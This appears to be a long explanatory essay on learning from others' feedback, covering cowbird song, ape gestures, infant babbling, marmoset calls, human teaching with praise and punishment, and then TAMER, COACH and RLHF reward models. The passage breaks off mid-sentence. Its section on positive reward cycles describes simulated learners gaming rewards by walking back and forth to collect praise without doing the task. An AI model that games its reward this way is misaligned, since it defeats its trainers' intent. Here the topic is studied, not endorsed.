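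*Cultural Transmission of Vocal Traditions in Cowbirds (Molothrus ater) Influences Courtship Patterns* (Freeberg, King and West, 2001) reports an analysis of more than 19,000 songs from male cowbirds. A cowbird song consists of a few clusters of low notes followed by a high whistle. South Dakota males put fewer notes in the first cluster than Indiana males do, and more in the third, which Indiana males often leave out. Young South Dakota males that lived with Indiana adults sang like Indiana males, and the difference persisted in the second generation.

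The males' upbringing also affected how females responded to their songs. Freeberg and colleagues played recordings to ten South Dakota females that had lived with other South Dakota birds. In one set of recordings, the females adopted the mating posture for 66% of songs from males with a South Dakota upbringing and 46% of songs from males with an Indiana upbringing. In another set, the figures were 65% and 36%.

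### Where the chain might break

These playbacks show that females respond to the difference between the songs, but they don't show that the preference is learned, because all ten females came from South Dakota and might have inherited a preference for its songs. The females that grew up with Indiana adults provide better evidence of learning, since they usually chose males with the same upbringing. However, they were choosing between males rather than recordings, and the males may have differed in more than song. The ratio of notes in the first two clusters of a male's song accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in which group of females he paired with, which is consistent with a preference for songs but leaves room for other influences.

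Earlier studies by West and King had suggested that female preferences hardly change with experience. Freeberg and colleagues think the method may have produced this result, because the females had lived in chambers with only one or two males. West now agrees that the chambers failed to stimulate learning and that females can modify their preferences when they live in flocks. *Song Preference in Female and Juvenile Songbirds*, a review, describes similar evidence from swamp sparrows. Researchers raised females in the laboratory and controlled what they heard. As adults, the females preferred songs they had heard when young to other songs from the same local population.

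Awkwardly, the evidence for different steps comes from very different conditions. West and King saw wing strokes affect males in small chambers, where females' preferences seemed fixed. Preferences changed in large flocks, where people can hardly see wing strokes, let alone record every one. West told Sridhar that the chambers were very unnatural and that she would rather show the effect in a flock.

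Dohme and colleagues later studied wing strokes in eight small flocks under more natural conditions. In seven of them, one female gave most of the wing strokes, and these females were choosier than the rest. This suggests that females also give such feedback outside the chambers. If wing strokes do pass songs between generations, a flock's songs might depend heavily on what one female happened to hear when she was young.

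Females may also acquire preferences more directly from each other. West says that females in the flocks appeared to learn by watching other females' wing strokes, so a female might come to like a song because another female had responded to it. The males would still be learning from a preference that others had passed on, but it could spread among females even if it had not begun with older males' songs.

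The most serious difficulty is that young males may copy older ones. Freeberg's young males lived with adult males all winter and spent more time near them than near females, so they could have learned Indiana songs by listening, without wing strokes from females. His experiments therefore give good evidence that songs and mating patterns pass between generations, but not that females pass the songs on.

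Copying might also explain how songs spread in the wild. In *Birds of a song sing together*, Magdaleno, Zaratzian and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 5,000 songs from 12 adult males caught near Santa Barbara. All 12 tended to favour the songs shared by the most other males when singing to females, and 11 did so when singing to males. Younger males hear these songs most often, so they may be more likely to learn them. Females also respond more strongly to shared songs, so their wing strokes could produce the same result.

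Young cowbirds don't need to see much of a behaviour to acquire it. Freeberg and White describe an experiment in which some young males spent a month of autumn in a flock of 60 birds, while others could see and hear the flock from next door but not join it. Adult males rarely compete by singing at that time of year, and observers counted only 54 songs in such contests from 23 adults over two months. In the following breeding season, the males that had joined the flock still took part in more singing contests and fights than those that had only watched. The experiment concerned how males behave towards each other rather than which songs they sing, and it does not show that females were responsible. But it makes it less safe to assume that a habit young males share with adults must have come from copying.

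Copying and encouragement may also work together. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* reports that young males copied an adult male's recorded song better when they heard it with a female present than when they heard it alone. Her calls may have signaled which attempts were good, or just encouraged the males to sing. A young male cowbird might likewise copy his songs from other males and learn from females which ones to keep.

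Such a division of labour seems likely. West recalls that males she and King raised by hand with only females for company developed abnormal song. A female can respond only to what a male sings, so she may not be able to bring out a whole song type if he never sings anything like it. This limits what wing strokes alone can transmit, but they can still determine which songs survive.

To separate the two routes, researchers would have to control what both sexes had heard. They could raise two groups of females, each hearing a different song, then remove the males that sang and house the females with young males that had all heard both songs equally often. If the males in each group came to favour the song that their females had grown up with, copying could not explain the difference. For the song to pass to another generation in this way, new females would have to hear those males and acquire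 the same preference.

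## Ape gestures and infant babbling shaped by a partner's responses

Young apes and human infants may learn from a partner's responses, much as male cowbirds learn from a female's wing strokes. An infant chimpanzee reaches up to its mother and she helps it climb on. A baby babbles and its mother smiles. In both cases, the infant behaves a little differently next time.

Researchers nonetheless label the two cases differently. *Gestural communication in subadult bonobos (Pan paniscus)*, a study of seven captive bonobos aged one to eight, concludes that they acquired most of their gestures through exchanges of this kind. It suggests that "some form of social learning" may explain a few special gestures, which seems to imply that the exchanges themselves are not social learning. But in Science News' *Babble Rousers*, the psychologist Michael Goldstein describes what he found in babbling infants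 as "a basic type of social learning".

### How an action becomes a gesture

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues call the process in apes ontogenetic ritualization. "Ontogenetic" means that it happens within an individual's lifetime, unlike the evolution of a threat display. *Great ape gestures* gives the example of an infant that wants to climb onto its mother:

1. The infant raises both hands, takes hold of its mother and climbs on.
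2. After many repetitions, the mother recognises how the movement begins. She starts to help as soon as the hands go up.
3. The infant comes to rely on this. It raises its hands and waits for her, without trying to take hold.

Raising the hands was once the first part of climbing, and now it works as a request.

*Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes observations by Frans Plooij that Tomasello built on. A chimpanzee mother lifts her young infant's arm to groom underneath it. By six and a half months, the infant may raise its own arm to make room for her. Plooij saw an 11-month-old infant raise its arm to get the grooming started.

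In these exchanges, the mother learns what the infant's raised hands predict, and the infant learns that raising them is enough to get her response. The infant's part is response-reinforcer learning, but it is rather like shaping in reverse. A trainer shaping a dog's behaviour demands more and more before giving the reward, whereas the mother accepts less and less. Neither the mother nor the infant starts with the finished gesture in mind.

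Tomasello contrasts this with imitation, by which children learn many of their words and so end up using the same words as the people they learned them from. An infant ape can ritualize a gesture without having seen another ape make it, and its mother may never make it herself. If apes copied their gestures, each group should have its own dialect. But according to *Great ape gestures*, researchers who compared individual repertoires found them no more alike within communities than between them. The bonobo study reports much the same result and cites it as evidence for ritualization.

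That inference goes too far. Equal similarity within and between groups counts against copying, but it would also occur if all the apes had inherited the same gestures. Graham, Rossano and Moore (2024), in *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, think that ritualization predicts more similarity within groups than between them, because groupmates interact with each other more. If so, the bonobo result counts slightly against ritualization, the theory it was supposed to support.

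### The case for an inherited repertoire

In 2011 Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne argued that apes inherit their gestures. They described 66 types of gesture in a community of wild chimpanzees in Uganda and found none unique to one individual. The longer they had watched a chimpanzee gesturing, the larger its repertoire appeared to be, so the gestures it seemed to lack were probably ones they hadn't seen yet. This would explain why earlier studies of small captive groups had found gestures unique to certain individuals. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans also share many gestures. Byrne's group estimates that apes could physically make more than 1,000 gestures but use only 70 to 90, and thinks that so much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

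Hobaiter and Byrne also compared two gestures with the actions they might have come from. One was a begging reach, which resembles taking food, and the other resembles moving a grooming partner into position. The gestures did not closely match the actions in detail. *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, which defends ritualization, objects that Hobaiter and Byrne chose these gestures because they resembled the actions, and then compared details such as palm angle and finger position.

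The objection seems fair, since an ape asking for food with its hand does not have to close the hand around the food. But it also makes ritualization hard to test by comparing movements, because a close match would fit the theory, and so would a loose one if repeated exchanges had reduced the movement.

Studies that follow mothers and infants over time provide more direct evidence. Graham and colleagues cite a study of captive bonobos in which some infant gestures developed from ordinary actions for setting off together. Researchers saw a similar pattern in wild chimpanzees, though some of them later concluded it showed only that infants need social experience to develop gestures. *Idiosyncratic gesture use in a mother-infant dyad in chimpanzees* describes a gesture peculiar to one wild pair. One pair cannot show where most gestures come from, but this case weakens the claim that researchers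 report such gestures only when they have observed too little.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence there is that gestures are inherited. *Social negotiation and “accents” in Western lowland gorillas’ gestural communication* says earlier studies found evidence of a genetic origin for only two of the 66 chimpanzee gestures and eight of about 100 gorilla gestures.

Kirsty Graham and colleagues reject both theories in favour of a third, the recruitment view. On this view, an ape that wants to climb on another can show it the first part of climbing. Apes have similar bodies and do similar things with them, so even a stranger should understand. The pair needs no shared history, and natural selection need not have favoured the gesture as a signal. The view predicts that apes will understand unfamiliar gestures from apes they have never met, which neither long practice nor copying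 could explain. The team includes researchers from both sides of the debate. Federico Rossano worked on the bonobo study that supports ritualization, and Graham has published with Byrne and Hobaiter.

If most gestures are inherited or recruited, an infant ape does not acquire them from its mother's responses, but those responses could still affect which gestures it uses. Hobaiter and Byrne found that young chimpanzees often try several gestures in a row to get one thing, and that older ones rely more on the gestures that work best. In Hoppitt and Laland's terms, the partner would then influence how often an ape performs a gesture, not whether the ape acquires it.

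### Smiles at the right moment

Nobody in these ape studies controlled how the mothers responded. Goldstein controlled how human mothers responded to their babies in an experiment he published in 2003 with Andrew King and Meredith West, who had discovered the cowbird's wing stroke. They studied 30 infants, eight months old on average, and their mothers, in two groups of 15 pairs.

Mothers and their babies first spent a session getting used to a playroom. The next day they played freely for ten minutes. For the following ten minutes, mothers in one group responded to their baby's sounds immediately by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby, without speaking. Mothers in the other group did the same when they heard an instruction over headphones, which usually did not come right after the baby had made a sound. Everyone then played freely for another ten minutes.

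Babies whose mothers responded to their sounds soon babbled in a more speech-like way. They produced more syllables such as "da" and "gu", breathed more deeply, and lost much of the nasal tone many had started with. In the last ten minutes they still babbled better than the other group, so the effect outlasted the special treatment, as Heyes requires of learning. But this is a weak test of how long the effect lasts, because by then the mothers were free to respond to their babies' sounds again.

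The second group was a yoked control, in which each baby received attention on a schedule set by a baby in the first group. Suppose a baby in the first group babbled after two minutes and again after five, and got a smile each time. Its partner in the second group would get smiles at the same times, whatever it was doing then. Both babies would receive the same amount of attention, but only the first could get it by babbling.

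Both groups received friendly attention but only one improved its babbling, so the improvement must have depended on the relation between the babies' sounds and the responses, which psychologists call contingency. A control group of babies whose mothers ignored them could not have shown this, because those babies would have lacked both attention and contingency. Some of the yoked smiles will have followed a sound by chance, but this should have made the difference between the groups smaller.

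The yoked control does not show that the response has to come from a person. *Did I just do that?* reports that six-month-olds learned in five minutes that their sounds controlled a display on a screen. Each group had 30 infants, and the control infants saw a similar display that did not depend on their sounds. The researchers discarded two recordings because the mother had interacted with her baby.

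*Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, in The Sector, describes another experiment, which compared a machine with a person. More than 60 babies aged seven or eight months played with either a toy car or a stranger. When some of the babies babbled, the car rolled forward and played a vowel, or the stranger made a similar sound, smiled and touched the baby's shoulder. The other babies got the same responses, but timed to another baby's babbling instead of their own. After ten minutes, the car or stranger stopped responding for two minutes. Every group became more vocal, but the increase was largest among babies with the responsive car. Animals often try harder at first when an expected reward fails to come, so these babies had probably learned that babbling moved the car.

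The screen and the car took the place of a person, as the imaginary feeder took the place of the dog's handler, and they show that babies can learn this kind of relation without one. Goldstein's main result was that babbling became more mature, and they do not show that a machine could cause that change.

### What the babies learned from their mothers

Why smiles improved the babbling rather than just increased it depends on which sounds the mothers responded to, and the press accounts differ. Science News says that they responded to their babies' vocalizations in general, while an ABC News column that KSL republished says that they responded when a sound was more speech-like.

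If the mothers favoured speech-like sounds, ordinary reinforcement explains the result well. The mothers would have used their knowledge of speech to judge the sounds, and so affected which ones the babies kept. Female cowbirds may pass on songs in much the same way.

If the mothers responded to every sound, reinforcement explains why the babies would babble more, but not why their babbling would improve. A responsive partner may encourage a baby to try more sounds, or to use the best ones it already has. Goldstein noted that eight-month-olds may already produce complex sounds occasionally. If this explanation is right, the baby would have learned from its mother's smile that sounds get attention, but not which sounds belong to speech.

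On either version, both the babies and the ritualizing apes learn socially by the interaction criterion but not by the performer criterion, since the infant makes the sound or movement itself. So neither criterion justifies counting the babbling as social learning but not the gestures.

The two cases may differ in their outcome. Babies who babble more maturely sound more like the people around them, whereas ritualization can leave each pair of apes with its own version of a gesture. Galef's definition requires an interaction to make animals more alike, so it fits the babies better, which may be part of why babbling seems more social. Another reason may be that Goldstein was arguing against people who thought infants learned to speak only by imitation, while researchers who study apes were using "social learning" for something close to imitation. The psychologist Susan Jones welcomed Goldstein's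 study because it explained more of language learning by what caretakers do, instead of attributing it all to an infant's special ability to imitate.

### Responses that also supply a model

A spoken reply can both reward an infant's sound and contain a better one, while a smile can only reward it. Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade tested spoken replies with infants aged nine and a half months in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008). Some mothers replied just after their baby babbled, while others replied at times that did not depend on the babbling.

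*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* explains that some babies heard a resonant vowel in reply, and others heard a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Together with the 2003 experiment, this gives three kinds of response, each with and without contingency.

| Mother's response | Depends on the baby's sounds | Does not depend on the baby's sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Smile, approach and touch | Babbling becomes more mature | Babbling does not change |
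| Resonant vowel | Baby produces more resonant vowels | Baby does not adopt the pattern |
| Word with consonants and vowels | Baby produces more consonant–vowel syllables | Baby does not adopt the pattern |

The left-hand column of the last two rows shows the effect of the model. Both groups of babies were rewarded with a spoken reply to their babbling, but they changed in different directions, so what the mother said must have made the difference. Comparing the two columns shows that the model wasn't enough by itself, because babies who heard speech at the wrong times did not take up its patterns.

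The babies' new sounds had the same form as their mothers' speech but different content. A baby might, for example, hear a word built from *b* and a vowel and respond with syllables built from *d* and a vowel. Goldstein and Schwade conclude that the infants had found a pattern in their mothers' replies and generalised from it.

If these babies learned the pattern, they are social learners even by the performer criterion, because their mothers produced it first. They probably meet the transmission criterion too, because the mothers had already acquired the patterns of their language and used them in a way that made the babies produce those patterns more often. That criterion also requires the effect to last, which a single short experiment cannot show.

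The babies needed both to hear a pattern and to get a reply that depended on what they had just done, which makes it hard to sort learners into those that learn from reward and those that learn from observing others. The reply may work because it comes while the baby can still compare it with its own sound, or because babies pay more attention to people who answer them. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

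### Marmosets whose parents call back

Marmosets are small monkeys that often call back to their infants. Newborns mostly cry, and over about two months they switch to the whistle-like phee calls of adults. Takahashi, Fenley and colleagues reported in *The developmental dynamics of marmoset monkey vocal production* (2015) that this switch depends partly on the parents.

The researchers followed ten infants and calculated a daily score for each by subtracting cries from phees and dividing by the total of both. An infant that made 30 phees and 70 cries would score (30 − 70)/100, or −0.4. The score rises above zero when phees outnumber cries. Infants whose parents replied to their calls more often reached that point much sooner. The correlation between the parents' reply rate and the day the score crossed zero was −0.88, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Parental calls that were not replies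 made no clear difference, and neither did how fast the infants gained weight.

Parents who reply a lot might also pass on genes for developing early. Takahashi and colleagues therefore checked six full siblings and found the same relation. Infants with better calls might also get more replies. *Vocal development in marmoset monkeys* (Teramoto, Takahashi and colleagues, 2019) found that neither the infants' growth nor their rate of phee calls predicted how much feedback they got, although ten infants are too few to rule out a modest effect.

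Teramoto and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the switch. It treats phee calls as difficult for a young animal because they take more muscular effort. That difficulty falls each day by *g* + *kF*, where *g* is physical growth, *F* is how often the parents reply, and *k* is how much the replies matter. Without *F*, the model could reproduce the average age at which infants switch but could not explain why some switch earlier than others.

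An experiment with twins provides better evidence that the replies cause the change. *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development* explains that researchers randomly assigned one twin to hear many replies and the other to hear few. They played recordings of a parent as the replies in half-hour sessions, and the twins spent most of the day with their families. According to The Transmitter, the first twin heard a phee one second after its cries, while the second heard replies after varying delays. The first twin produced phee-like calls earlier, even after the researchers allowed for weight gain.

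This is strong evidence that replies have an effect, but the second twin was not a yoked control. It heard fewer recordings, and they were timed less well, so the amount of sound might have contributed. The experiment also can't show whether the replies worked as rewards or as models to copy, because the recorded reply was a phee, the same call that the infants were learning to make. Researchers could test whether the infants needed to hear a phee by answering other infants just as promptly with a different friendly call.

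Gultekin and Hage (2017), in *Limiting parental feedback disrupts vocal development in marmoset monkeys*, found that marmosets separated from their parents after the third month still used infant calls when they were nearly adult. The separation deprived them of their parents' replies, but also of their parents' company and ordinary calls, and any of these losses might have slowed their vocal development.

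Replies also do not speed up every part of infants' vocal development. *Early development of turn-taking with parents shapes vocal acoustics* reports that marmosets with more responsive parents were no quicker to learn to take turns in calling. *Vocal taking turns is premature at birth* describes the traditional view that monkeys mostly inherit their calls, since infants born deaf or raised without hearing others can still produce the whole repertoire.

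A marmoset whose parents answer promptly may therefore only develop a call sooner than it would have anyway. That is enough for Hoppitt and Laland's transmission criterion, but because the parent largely inherited the call, it is doubtful whether the parent ever acquired it in their sense. The human mothers, by contrast, had certainly learned the words they said to their babies.

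## People who teach with reward and punishment

People often use reward and punishment to teach, whereas a marmoset that answers its infant probably isn't trying to teach it anything. For example, parents praise a toddler for using the toilet, and an owner scolds a dog for walking on the flowerbeds. Psychologists call this evaluative feedback. It indicates how good an action was without showing what the right action is.

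A toddler who is praised for using the toilet may do it again to get more praise, or may conclude that it is the correct thing to do and carry on after the praise stops. A learner can treat praise either as a reward to collect or as a message about what the teacher wants. These are hard to tell apart when the task is one simple action, because both lead to the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour in tasks that take several steps.

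### Why praising every step can backfire

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Suppose the path is four steps long, each biscuit is worth 1 point to Fido, and training ends for the day when he enters the house or has taken ten steps.

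If Fido walks straight to the house, he earns 4 points. But he could also step forward and back repeatedly. If his owner ignores backward steps, three of these round trips take six steps and earn 3 points. He then has just enough steps left to walk to the house, which brings his total to 7. With no limit on steps, he would earn the most by never going in. Researchers call such a round trip a positive reward cycle, because the learner comes back to where it started with a net gain.

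The owner could break the cycle by punishing backward steps, but the punishment would have to cancel the whole biscuit. If a mild scolding took half a point from Fido, each round trip would still earn him half a point, and he could finish the day with 5.5 points. Or she could give him biscuits only when he reaches the house.

None of this is a problem if Fido treats biscuits as messages. Ho and colleagues model such a learner with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Feedback *f* runs from −1 (the worst punishment) to 1 (the best reward). The likelihood of feedback *f* is 1/(1 + e^(−2*f*)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(2*f*)) if it was wrong. For the best reward, these likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.12.

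Suppose Fido can go up or right from his starting point and thinks his owner is equally likely to want either. If he goes up and gets the best reward, the probability that up is correct rises from 50% to 88%. If he does it again with the same result, the probability rises to 98%. Repeating the step after that would teach him little, so he has no reason to go back. If his owner does nothing, *f* is 0 and both likelihoods are one half, so his estimate doesn't change.

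### How people trained virtual dogs and children

Ho and colleagues wanted to know which kind of learner people act as though they are teaching. They recruited participants online to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four squares were garden. Participants responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock to scolding, doing nothing, praise and finally a few treats.

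In the first experiment, 39 people trained 24 different dogs, each of which took a single step. The researchers also asked participants which combinations of punishments and rewards a dog would accept, such as one shock followed by two biscuits, to check whether the participants themselves would expect a dog to gain from the longer cycles. Thirty-six participants had created at least one positive cycle. On average, a dog that walked most of the way along the path and came back through the garden would have gained 1.2 points, on a scale where a treat is worth 1.

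The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants to test whether physical feedback works as reward and punishment while verbal feedback, such as praise or scolding, works as a message. Half the participants could use only physical feedback, such as a rub or a tap, and half only verbal feedback. The results were nearly the same, with 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group creating cycles.

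In the first experiment, the participants punished about as much as they rewarded, but not in the places that would have broken the cycles. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, attribute the same problem, which they call "positive circuits", to a human bias towards giving positive reward. That bias does not explain the first experiment well, because the average response across all the moves was almost exactly zero.

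They also taught in different ways. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as we would expect if they were sending messages about actions. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

In the next experiment, participants trained one dog that got better over several days whatever they did. After it had performed perfectly for two days, the researchers made it walk the loop through the garden, and participants still gave it a net reward, averaging 0.67. In another group, which had seen seven perfect days, the average was 0.19, not clearly different from zero. This weakens the evidence somewhat, since people may stop creating at least this cycle if training goes on long enough. But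 participants were still rewarding each correct step along the path, which can be enough to sustain other cycles.

The last experiments, three rounds with 180 participants each, used learners that did respond to feedback. Some learners maximised reward and others inferred which actions were correct. The learner appeared as a dog in two rounds and in the third as Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on a white carpet. People managed to teach both kinds of learner to keep to the path, but they were much better at teaching the whole task to the learners that inferred the correct actions. The reward maximisers often went back and forth collecting praise, and people did not praise them less in response.

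Reward maximisers could learn the task. A simulated teacher could train every learner by giving a large reward for reaching the house and a moderate punishment for walking backwards or entering the garden. In the first of the three rounds, people also had more trouble training learners that were better at maximising reward.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Their experiments show convincingly that people don't teach in the way a reward maximiser needs. It is less certain that the participants were communicating, because someone who failed to foresee the cycles would have given much the same feedback. Ho and colleagues mention that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by mistake. Lack of foresight doesn't fully explain why some participants watched a dog walk back and forth and still praised it, but they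 may not have known what else to try.

The experiments also tested only teachers, since all the learners were computer programs. Ho and colleagues think that real dogs and children probably interpret feedback as communication, because people do succeed in teaching them. That success doesn't quite show this, because much of what people teach dogs consists of single actions, such as sitting, which a dog can learn whether it interprets a biscuit as communication or just as a reward.

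### How learners take praise

An earlier theoretical paper, *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), considers the learner's side and distinguishes reward from value. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, whereas opening the jar has value only because it leads to honey. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys could be rewarding her for sharing, or telling her that sharing has value, perhaps because it leads to friendship.

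The difference matters once he stops praising her. If she shares only to get praise, she should gradually stop sharing, just as a rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. If she has taken the praise as information, his silence gives her no reason to change her mind. She may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which psychologists call internalisation.

Treating feedback as information also lets a child learn more from it. In another of their examples, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny knife. If he works out why she scolded him, he can infer that he shouldn't climb onto the counter or touch the knife either. He also has no reason to avoid the refrigerator, although it was just as close when she scolded him.

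Some of the evidence that Ho and colleagues review fits this account. In a 2011 study by Lucy Cooke and colleagues, children got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of the vegetable than children who had been offered it without a reward. They may have internalised a liking for it, though they might also have got used to the taste by eating more of it.

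Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a finding by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer that is harder to explain by reward alone. Learners took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they thought the teacher did not know how able they were. The reverse was true when they thought the teacher did know. Someone who gets warm praise for an easy task, for example, may conclude that the teacher expected little of them. The words are the same, so the learner's beliefs about the teacher must make the difference.

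People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it sends a clear message. *Punishment*, a conference abstract on the same question, adds that people sometimes prefer the harmless kind. These results concern what people expect to work, which may differ from what actually works.

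### Approval and the origin of human culture

If children can learn this much from approval, approval may have been important in human evolution. In 2004 Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro argued that it made human culture possible. Other primates learn from each other, but their traditions do not build up over generations as human ones do. Many theorists had attributed this difference to humans being better at imitation. Castro and Toro thought better imitation was necessary but not enough. In their view, the decisive change came when some of our ancestors began to approve or disapprove of what their offspring had learned.

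Castro and Toro's reasoning resembles the mushroom example. Without a parent's reaction, a young animal has to find out for itself whether a behaviour it has copied is worth keeping. They thought that parents could have started guiding their young in this way before language.

Their argument fits the scarcity of coaching in other animals. Ho and colleagues found little good evidence of it in their review, and consider the cowbird's wing stroke the closest case. A fieldworker saw a high-ranking baboon threaten younger baboons that tried to eat poisoned fruit, but this is a single anecdote. Dario Maestripieri tested whether macaque mothers encourage their infants to walk by puckering their lips at them. Infants whose mothers did this walked significantly more than other infants in only one of the 12 weeks he studied.

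Ho and colleagues explain the scarcity of coaching in other animals differently. They think coaching is inefficient unless the learner can work out what the teacher means, and that other animals are much worse at this than humans. If so, the decisive change may have been in children rather than their parents. The evidence from other animals can't settle this, because coaching would be rare whether they lacked the ability to coach or the ability to interpret coaching.

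Customs that bring no benefit make the disagreement clearer. Castro and Toro wanted to explain why people pass on even useless or harmful behaviour. If approval works only as a reward, a useful habit can outlast the parents because it eventually brings its own rewards, but a useless habit should fade once nobody approves of it. The useless habit lasts only if the neighbours keep approving or the children have internalised it, and internalisation depends on the learner.

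Approval may not have been special among ways of teaching. Kline (2015), in *How to learn about teaching*, suggests that teaching may make transmission more accurate by narrowing the inferences learners make. Demonstrations and instructions can do that too. Approval leaves no fossils, so it would be hard to show that it came before other ways of teaching.

### TAMER and COACH

Programmers who want a machine to learn from a person's feedback must decide how the machine will use it. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built an early system called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). They wanted people to be able to pass on what they know about a task even if they cannot program (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009).

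A person watches the program TAMER act and gives it positive or negative scores. TAMER learns to predict the score for each possible action and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone report that the program learned to clear more than 50 lines in Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer.

TAMER chooses its next action by that action's score alone, without adding up future scores. This protects it from positive reward cycles. At every point on Fido's path, a step forward earns a biscuit and a step back earns nothing, so a learner that considers only the next step walks straight to the house. Knox and Stone could ignore later rewards because a human trainer has usually already taken the longer term into account. However, Ho and colleagues say that such a learner can't usefully generalise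 from feedback to future actions.

TAMER also assumes that a given action deserves the same score whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people score that way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third round every dog behaved fairly well, taking a safe but indirect route.

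People scored the first step of that third round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been fairly good all along, and −10.8 if it had been perfect. People rewarded the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", to treat feedback as a judgment relative to what the learner currently does. They model a trainer's score with a quantity called the advantage:

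A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is how well things will turn out if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s*, and V(s) is how well they will turn out on average if it behaves as usual. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the learner nearly always chooses the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action scores about 5. Once it nearly always chooses the middle action, V is about 5 and that action scores about 0. Once it has learned to choose the best, V is about 10 and the middle action scores about −5. A trainer who gives these scores rewards the middle action at first, later ignores it, and finally punishes it, as people often do.

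COACH makes an action more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one. It changes nothing when there is no score, so a trainer can stop praising an action the learner has mastered.

The team compared the two systems on a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three, but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. It also sometimes unlearned behaviours. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. When the trainer later gave it just one, it started to move. The single reward was less than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so that prediction fell below the one for moving forward. The comparison is informal, since one of the researchers did the training, but it shows how praise can have the wrong effect when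 a machine treats it as an amount to predict.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, says that both TAMER and COACH interpret feedback as something like value. Unlike the message-reading Fido, neither works out which route the trainer has in mind. A method called SABL comes closer. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it treats feedback as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wants, and it can also learn how often a particular trainer praises or scolds. If a trainer usually scolds mistakes, silence suggests that an action was right.

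Researchers have since built versions of these systems with larger neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents such a version of COACH and contrasts its use of direct feedback with attempts to learn human preferences. Chatbot developers have largely replaced live scoring with a reward model that learns preferences from raters' comparisons.

### Why the classification depends on the learner

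The same biscuit can be a reward for one learner and information about the teacher for another. In either case, Fido's learning is classified like a clicker-trained dog's, as social by the interaction criterion but not by the performer criterion. He learns which steps bring biscuits if he maximises reward, but which route his owner wants if he treats biscuits as messages. Whether he has learned something about her therefore depends partly on how he treats the biscuits, and nobody could find out just by watching her hand them out.

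*taxonomies for teaching and learning* (2014), a blog post, also classifies teaching by what the learner can infer. The learner might infer only that an action causes a result, or also that somebody chose the action as the best way to get that result, or that a teacher chose it as a useful example. The post counts opportunity provisioning as non-social learning, so a meerkat pup practising on a disabled scorpion would not be learning socially, even though the adult that brought the scorpion was teaching.

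This also changes the effect of replacing a dog's handler with an automatic feeder. Suppose Fido discovers that his biscuits have been coming from a broken feeder, which happened to drop one whenever he stepped towards the house. If he maximises reward, he has no reason to behave differently, because the biscuits are as good as before. But if he has been using them to work out what his owner wants, he has to start again, because she wasn't communicating with him.

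## Language models rewarded by human raters

TAMER and COACH learned from a trainer who watched them act and responded immediately. A language model writes far more answers in training than people could score this way, so developers have people judge only a small sample and use the reward model to score the rest. The whole method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

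### From comparisons to a reward

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater reads both and marks the better one.
3. Developers fit the reward model to many such comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the answers raters preferred.
4. The language model, now called the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

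Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people are more consistent at comparing, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 more than B, the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and if A scores 3 more, it is 0.95. Only the gap matters, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probabilities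 to the choices that raters made.

The policy then tries to earn high scores without changing too much. Its objective is to maximise

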